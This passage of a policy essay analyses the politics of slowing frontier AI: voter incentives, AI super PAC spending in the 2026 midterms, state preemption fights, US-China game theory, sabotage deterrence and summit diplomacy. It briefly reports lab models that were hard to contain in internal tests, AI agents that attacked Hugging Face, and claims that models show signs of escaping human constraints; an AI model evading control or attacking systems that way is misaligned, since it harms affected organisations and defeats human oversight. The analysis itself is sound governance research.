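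Both accusations have a factual basis, since Anthropic dropped the commitment and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Neither shows that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop.

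Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's point matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. Keeping models internal would protect the public from misuse, but a company could still use them to build their successors. Keeping them internal would also hide more of each company's progress from its rivals, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes it tempting to race in secret. A company that withholds a model out of caution may therefore look the same to outsiders as one that is racing, unless it lets them check.

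## What voters reward and what politicians do

AI companies that say they cannot slow down alone want governments to help. Democratic governments act partly on what politicians expect will win or lose votes, and voters mostly judge politicians by visible results. This works fairly well for problems like bad roads, but badly for a danger that has not struck yet and that few people have time to study.

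### Why most citizens leave AI policy to others

Suppose a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding her district's race for Congress, and better AI policy would be worth $5,000 to her. Even if her representative could deliver that policy alone, an informed vote would be worth half a cent to her, and reading enough to cast it might take ten hours. Political economists use the term "rational ignorance" for the decision not to do that reading.

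A voter has more reason to read about a policy if she cares about other people. If the policy is worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, a one-in-a-million chance of getting it is worth $30,000 to the country. If her representative has only a 1% chance of deciding the matter, that falls to $300. But this assumes she can work out which policy is better, and the specialists she would be reading disagree.

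Her own interests may also conflict. She might use a chatbot at work, worry that it will replace her, and own shares in AI companies through her pension. Much of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown in AI that made her job safer could shrink her retirement savings.

### What people want and what decides their vote

Most Americans would still like AI to develop more slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran in late September. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

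About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. In another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and most worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own.

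These views are older than the summer's hacking incidents. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. The voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of the voters wanted slower development. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would leave that to technology companies. The researchers invited 8,000 experts, so the few who answered may not be typical.

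But people can favour a policy without basing their vote on it. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 midterm voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a survey that ranked living costs and health care well ahead of AI. Bonica's *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates* (2026) found that more voters called government corruption crucial to their vote than any other issue. These polls may understate AI's influence a little, because someone who fears losing their job to AI would probably answer "the economy".

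When people vote for a candidate, they vote on every issue at once. Someone who wants stricter AI rules but cares more about grocery prices will choose the candidate with the better plan for prices, and the winner can't tell from that vote what the person wanted on AI. Ballot measures avoid this problem because people vote on one issue at a time. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

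Those results show how strongly people feel about data centres, but they are a poor guide to what people think about testing frontier models. People who live near a data centre may expect noise and higher electricity bills. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic says he thinks the hostility is largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, politicians could satisfy many angry voters by blocking a data centre, but the company would then build elsewhere and its models would be no less dangerous.

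Politicians also gain little from a popular position if their opponents hold it too. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of the issue. So a party could still win votes on AI, but neither has yet convinced most people that it would handle the issue better.

### Why prevention pays politicians badly

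The best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined records of disasters, federal spending and election returns for presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It tested whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more, looking separately at relief after a disaster and preparedness before one.

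Doubling spending on disaster relief before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point on average. Voters did not detectably reward spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage.

Governments have behaved accordingly. Only 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to preparedness, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). That small share also weakens the evidence about voters, who can hardly reward spending too small to notice. The same article describes a later study, which found that people opposed preparedness mainly because they didn't know or misunderstood its advantages over relief, not because they had never lived through a disaster. Politicians may therefore be able to win support for preparedness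 by explaining those advantages.

Short terms in office make the problem worse when disasters are rare. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of one during a president's four-year term is about 19%. A president who funds a precaution therefore has about a four in five chance of finishing the term before anyone needs it. For a member of the House of Representatives, who faces voters every two years, the chance of a disaster during a term is only about 10%.

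If the chance of an AI disaster were 30% a year, the chance of one within a four-year term would be 76%, so even a selfish president would have a good reason to act. People who expect dangerous AI soon may therefore have less reason to worry about short terms than climate campaigners do, as long as politicians share their expectation.

Even when a danger is approaching fast, politicians have trouble claiming credit for preventing it. Suppose a law forces a company to test a model for three more months, and the tests reveal a flaw that would have let criminals shut down hospitals. The company fixes the flaw, but voters see only a late product and some complaints about red tape. People still argue over whether the enormous effort to repair computers before the year 2000 was necessary, partly because so little went wrong.

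A politician who does nothing to prevent an AI disaster can blame the company if one happens, and then hand out relief. This is bad for the country if it can't recover from the disaster, but in all milder cases it may win more votes than prevention would.

### Concentrated gains and spread-out costs

Politicians listen to organised groups as well as voters. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The small group can therefore win even when the large one has more to lose in total.

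Suppose a safety law would cost five AI companies $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. Its benefits would total $3 billion and its costs $1 billion. Suppose also that $1 million of lobbying lowers the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $2 million to each company, so any one of them would fund the lobbying by itself. A citizen who raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point would gain an expected ten cents.

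Citizens could pool their money, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Companies face the same temptation, since all five benefit when one of them lobbies, but each has so much at stake that one usually pays anyway.

Olson's argument implies that the companies will outspend the public, and that politicians will hear far more from those who would lose money under a rule than from those it would protect, though the side that spends more can still lose elections.

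### Political money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, dominated AI-related spending in the US midterms. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million to push for light AI regulation and a single set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

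Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave $1 million himself. Anthropic also gave millions to a related non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

Altogether, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. These are some of the contests, from the two Stan and Sledge articles on the results and spending and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

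| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (White counts $4.1 million) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
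| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost his seat |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |

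Bores was Leading the Future's main target because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. His defeat was not a clear success for the group, because the safety-backed side outspent it by almost two to one and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept he thought the money had raised AI's profile as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

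After the primaries, the industry became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Spending on safe seats can still help a political network by raising its win rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, boasted that it had backed winners in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The high overall rate matters because much of the network's power comes from lawmakers' fear of it. A legislator can be deterred from sponsoring an AI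 bill just by the thought that $8 million might be spent against them before the next election.

As Olson would have predicted, nearly all the money on both sides came from people with a large stake in AI. Anthropic's support gave voters who wanted stricter rules a well-funded ally, but they did not build it themselves, and Anthropic could withdraw when its interests change. The Guardrails Alliance came closest to a movement of ordinary people, but its budget was a small fraction of the others'.

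The election is weaker evidence that AI groups' spending failed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped shape important races. But Democrats won control of Congress, and about four in ten voters meant their vote for Congress to oppose Trump, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). Many of the Republicans whom AI groups backed would probably have lost even if AI had not been an issue.

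Small groups also find it harder to get their way in elections than in most settings, because opponents can tell voters who is paying. For example, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". A clause deep in a long bill attracts much less attention, so the industry's losses in November do not show that its lobbying will fail too.

### The fight over state laws

Much of the money went toward influencing which level of government would write the rules. Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws. Several states acted while Congress moved slowly. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. He describes them as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

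Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that because a company can't easily train a separate model for each state, the strictest large state may end up deciding what the whole country can use, even though people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. Fifty sets of paperwork would also burden small developers more than large ones.

That argument supports a national standard, but not removing state laws before there is one. Stan's description of Leading the Future's goals combines two separate aims, a single national set of rules and light regulation. Anthropic also wants a federal transparency standard, and Amodei would follow it with mandatory testing. A company whose only real objection was to the patchwork of state laws could accept a strict national law. So far, the three state laws also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests, since they have broadly similar requirements.

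The attempts to override the states did not go as we would expect from Olson's argument. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters also failed to get preemption into that year's defence bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel a state law by himself.

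Technology companies had plenty of money and a clear goal, but they lost heavily in the Senate, partly because governors and state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban. These officials would have lost some of their own power, and there are few enough of them to organise easily. By defending that power, they also served the public's scattered interest in AI safety.

State laws may also make a federal law more likely. Each new one gives the industry another reason to want a single standard, and companies that want Congress to override the states may have to accept real duties in exchange. If Congress overrode the states first, companies would have much less reason to bargain.

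### How quickly the incentives moved

In 2026, American politicians' interest in AI grew faster than one would predict from the theory that voters react slowly and lobbies are powerful. Amodei treats Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at hacking, as the turning point. He argues that it proved AI models are now tools of national strategic importance, and reports that many policymakers have become more open to acting.

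Trump began his term by rescinding President Biden's disclosure rules, but he has since changed direction somewhat. In June, Amodei welcomed an executive order from Trump as an incremental step towards a larger role for government, though he wanted it to require testing. In September, Trump brought the leading developers together to sign a voluntary safety accord, but he still rejects a general slowdown.

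In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Three months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further than Amodei's proposals. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

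The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban. Meanwhile, the outgoing Congress was considering stricter controls on chip exports in its annual defence bill, to which some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies.

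Democrats will control the new Congress, but Trump can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law that the president opposes would need many Republican votes. In polls, most Republican voters say AI is moving too fast, which makes it somewhat safer politically for Republicans in Congress to support such a law. Whether they do probably depends on how many voters come to care enough to vote against them for not acting.

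Attention can also fade, and it tends to follow whatever went wrong last. Mythos made politicians think about hacking and data centres made them think about electricity bills, but neither gives them much reason to prepare for a danger that has not yet made frightening news. A visible accident that does limited harm may do the most for prevention, because voters would remember it and there would still be time to act, but nobody can count on the first serious accident being small.

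### Giving citizens and lawmakers better reasons to prepare

A citizens' assembly is one way to counter rational ignorance. Organisers randomly select perhaps 100 people to resemble the population and pay them for their time. The members question experts and then recommend a policy. A member with one vote in 100 has far more reason to study the issue than a voter with one in several hundred thousand. Because members are chosen at random, lobbyists cannot build relationships with them in advance.

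Ireland provides the best-known success. For decades, its politicians had avoided changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge, which first met in 2016, recommended a change, and 66% of voters approved one in a 2018 referendum. The assembly gave politicians evidence they had lacked of what voters would accept after thinking about the issue.

Governments can still reject what a citizens' assembly proposes. In 2019 and 2020, a convention of 150 French citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. An assembly improves the public's advice but gives politicians no new reason to take it. Ireland's referendum gave them a reason, because the voters themselves made the decision.

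For AI, an assembly would be most useful on questions of value, such as how long a delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. It would be much less useful for judging whether a hacking test is good enough. It would also have to work quickly. Ireland took about a year and a half from the first meeting to the vote, and the leading AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

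Independent scientific advice helps with the technical questions. *The International AI Safety Report* already gives governments a shared summary of the evidence, so legislators do not have to choose between a company's account and a campaigner's. Those who disagree about policy can at least start from the same facts, and they can cite a respected body's warning when voters ask why they spent money on prevention.

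But advisers depend on the same politicians. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members and closed it in 1995 to save money. Few voters noticed, and Healy and Malhotra found the same problem with preparedness in general. Multi-year funding and appointments that outlast an election would make such a body harder to close, but also harder to correct if it became biased.

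The study of disaster preparedness also suggests an easier remedy. If voters oppose prevention mostly because they do not know what it saves, politicians and journalists can tell them. For hurricanes, they can cite the $15 saved for each dollar spent. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, because nobody knows how likely the disasters are or how well the precautions work.

### The risk of bad law

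If politicians become more responsive to public alarm, they may pass popular laws that respond to a real danger but make people less safe. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, frightened voters helped persuade Germany's government to close working reactors, and for years the country burned more coal than it otherwise would have.

In a 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most, and about 4% named regulation, whether too little, too much or the wrong kind. One feared "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions". Another 5% named hype, and 5% named the public's misunderstanding of AI. The researchers were also much more positive about AI than the public, with 87% saying its benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate poll.

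AI researchers' optimism may come from knowing more about AI or from earning a living by it, and a survey can't separate the two. Researchers and the British public largely agreed on the harms, most often choosing disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This agreement makes it harder to dismiss public concern as ignorance.

Amodei gives a more practical version of the objection. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the serious risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. His company, Anthropic, would find such rules easier to follow than many newcomers would, and Axios expected critics to accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance.

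The Sanders and Casar bill shows how hard it is to draft such a law. Reason objects in a headline that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use, which can easily happen when a law bans a list of warning traits. Casar's narrower ban has a similar problem because AI already writes most of the code at leading companies. A strict reading could forbid ordinary programming, and a loose one could let companies decide when they have violated the ban.

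Bad drafting is a much stronger reason to avoid broad bans than to avoid disclosure rules. If a reporting requirement turns out to be useless, Congress can repeal it after companies have wasted some money. A ban that stops valuable medical research does more harm before it is repealed, and if Congress creates a new department, its thousands of employees would resist abolishing it.

Politicians have most reason to act just after something frightening happens, when they have least time to think. They could write and debate bills in calmer periods and keep them ready, which is close to what Amodei says safety advocates had been trying to do with their earlier proposals. They could also give an emergency law an expiry date, so that Congress has to reconsider it once it knows more. But that second vote might come after most voters have stopped paying attention, while companies that dislike the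 law would still have reason to lobby.

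## Why rival governments hesitate to restrain their own companies

A government with enough votes to slow its AI companies may still hold off, because other countries' companies would carry on. A law can bind every competitor within one country, but nobody can pass one that binds companies in both the United States and China. Each government therefore has to guess what the other will do, and a wrong guess could have very serious consequences.

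### The security dilemma

When one state takes steps to protect itself, another often sees them as a threat and responds in kind, which leaves both less safe. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

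AI fits the second condition well. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview for defence, but a Chinese official could reasonably have seen it as a powerful hacking tool that China lacked. Even safety research can look threatening, since an army would be more willing to use AI agents that reliably follow orders.

### Losing the race or losing control

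Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on whether their leaders fear losing the race more than losing control of the technology.

Suppose a leader values winning alone at 10, being left behind at -10, and losing control of AI at -100, whoever causes it. If neither state races, the payoff is 0.

| Chance of losing control | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Game |
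|---|---|---|---|
| 5% with one racer, 8% with two | Racing brings 10 − 5 = 5, so race | Racing costs 8 and holding back costs 15, so race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% with one racer, 20% with two | Racing brings 10 − 15 = −5, so hold back | Racing costs 20 and holding back costs 25, so race | Assurance game |
| 15% with one racer, 30% with two | Racing brings −5, so hold back | Racing costs 30 and holding back costs 25, so hold back | Neither, because restraint always pays |

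With these values, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a lone racer has more than a 10% chance of losing control. The value a leader places on winning matters just as much. A leader who valued winning at 20 would still race at a 15% risk of losing control, whatever the rival did.

Much evidence suggests that leaders care more about the race. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that the United States and China both hope for an AI advantage that no rival could match. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it wants to. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic,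 who wants to slow down, wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

The best evidence for an assurance game is that neither country could escape the worst outcomes. Analysts told ABC News that an extinction event would devastate both countries and that AI-assisted terrorism could endanger them, though the analysts disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. The two governments have also cooperated when a shared danger was obvious, as in 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

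The incentives facing the United States and China probably vary from issue to issue. Neither gives up much by keeping a machine from starting a nuclear war. But if training of frontier models slowed, the United States would lose part of its lead, and China might lose its chance to catch up.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to change these payoffs that requires little trust between rivals. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a rival were building AI strong enough to dominate a great power, that power would sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks on training runs at first, and with physical attacks on data centres if those failed.

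If every state expects this, none gains much by trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

In the top row of the table, a state that races alone gains 5. Suppose sabotage succeeds 60% of the time, and when it succeeds, it stops the project before any harm is done and destroys an investment worth 4. Racing alone then brings an average of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 4, or −0.4, so the state would hold back if its rival did. But if sabotage succeeds only half the time, racing alone brings 0.5, and the threat of sabotage no longer deters the state.

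Governments would struggle to see whether a rival was restraining its companies. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that runs chatbots, and better training methods may be undetectable from outside the company. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not settle whether the company's rate of progress had doubled, and foreign spies would usually know much less.

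Spies would also raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival makes a real bid for dominance. If spies catch 80% of real bids but also raise the alarm in 10% of the other years, about 70% of their alarms will be false, and a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack ordinary companies.

The other main objection is that a state might retaliate if its data centres are attacked, and neither side can be sure where the exchange would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build large data centres far from cities. Building them there would limit the deaths from a strike, but it might also make a strike more tempting.

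The proposal also creates a security dilemma. Protecting a model from thieves makes it harder to sabotage, so a rival could mistake ordinary security for preparation to race ahead. Still, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone endorses it, and a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let others check that its projects are harmless.

### From Bletchley to Beijing

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain acknowledging that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks.

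By the Paris summit in February 2025, governments had lost much of their interest in safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

Direct talks between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024, and the agreement on nuclear weapons followed that November. The talks produced little else until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. He and Xi then agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They also chartered a Board of Trade, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes it as a management device that seems to leave out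 the hardest questions, including AI, advanced chips and export controls.

### The September summit

The United States and China started their AI dialogue modestly, as part of trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and China's Commerce Ministry described their AI talks as the first under the two countries' trade mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

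Relations between the US and China over AI were poor at the time. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

During his state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, Xi said at the White House that AI should stay "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took the post to mean that Trump still opposed guardrails.

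Each government then published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
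| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | No mention |

The texts match closely on substance, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. But the texts don't even use the same name for the technology. China also didn't want the talks to replace wider ones. Its foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

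Neither list includes any limit on what companies may build, and the governments left the channel largely undefined. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

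The channel could still be useful. Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Chinese officials would have had to guess whether the break-in was an accident or an American attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, without the two sides having to trust each other first.

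However, a government can't warn others about an incident that its own companies haven't noticed or reported, as was the case at first with OpenAI in July. Another researcher told Lim and Kok that the plan left out private companies. The other government also has to answer when it is contacted. In 1999, after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

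### What happened in November

The leaders met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The main reported result was an agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to remarks by Bessent on 20 November (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations. The difference is large, because under the second description a general could approve a campaign and leave every strike in it to a machine.

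Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi said the countries should communicate more about AI safety and keep AI under human control. It also does not mention a session of the AI Dialogue or a working incident channel, so it is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

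### Signs in both directions

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

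Xi's speeches about human control are weak evidence, because a country that is behind would call for restraint in either game. The Qiushi essay is somewhat better evidence, since the journal mainly addresses the party's own officials. The most convincing sign would be an announcement that China will slow its companies, but China has not made one.

Trump has mostly spoken against restricting AI. He told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, and he promised to block attempts to stifle it. Press accounts differ on whether he was rejecting strict regulation in general (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026) or only global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). If he meant only global rules, he could still accept a national law or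 a narrow deal with China.

The day he met Xi, a new American rule on chips took effect. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting abroad the chips they could not import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

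American officials can call the rule defensive, and Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. To Beijing, the rule looks like an attempt to hold China back, and it gives China more reason to make its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its strongest means of pressure.

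Whether the rule makes AI safer depends on what the United States does with the extra time. A longer lead would let American companies spend more months on testing without falling behind. If they use those months to build stronger models instead, the rule widens their lead without slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Trump's statements make this outcome more likely.

Governments can also loosen chip controls as part of a bargain. Around the May summit, Washington eased some of its controls while China suspended restrictions on rare earths and critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. So the two governments can trade concessions on AI, even if they have mostly done it for economic reasons.

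### What middle powers can gain or lose

Countries such as Britain, France, India and Japan would share the harm from an AI catastrophe but have little say over the companies most likely to cause one. They would benefit from American and Chinese restraint without having to slow frontier companies of their own. Wilkinson and colleagues find that they are still reluctant to press for strict rules, because they fear losing access to the best models. Britain's government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. The European Union has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, partly because it fears an American backlash.

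The rivalry can also cost them business. The November rule discourages countries that host large data centres from renting their chips to Chinese customers.

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits can fix this. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, just as the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety and the 2008 financial crisis led to new rules for banks. Countries that had prepared could help write the rules that the others would have to accept. They therefore recommend drafting agreements in advance, giving national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and building private channels between diplomats and between experts.

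These preparations are cheap and would be useful in smaller emergencies too. But a crisis may not bring rivals together, and the paper itself treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Chernobyl was plainly an accident at a Soviet reactor, whereas each side might blame the other for an AI system that shut down a power grid. Middle powers such as Singapore or Switzerland could help by investigating such an incident, because rivals who would reject each other's findings might believe theirs.

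The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also have more direct influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of those chips. These countries could ask for a seat in negotiations in return for helping with export controls. This would be risky, though, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection and all three trade heavily with China.

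## How an international agreement could be checked and enforced

No court can make a powerful state sign a treaty or stay in one. A treaty lasts only while its members would rather be in it than out, so its terms have to give them reasons to stay. The economist Barrett, who ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, has also modelled how few members an agreement can end up with when its terms don't give states such reasons.

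### Why a treaty can get stuck at three members

In a simple version of Barrett's model, a state that holds back gives up 2.5 units of payoff and adds 1 unit to every state's payoff, including its own. A state that holds back alone therefore loses 1.5 units overall. If ten states all hold back, each gains 10 − 2.5, or 7.5.

Three states can form a stable treaty, in which each gains 3 − 2.5, or 0.5. If one left, the other two would each lose 0.5, so they would leave too, and the first would get 0 instead of 0.5. Each state outside the treaty gains the full 3, but would get only 4 − 2.5, or 1.5, by becoming the fourth member, so it stays out. Together, the ten states gain 22.5 out of a possible 75.

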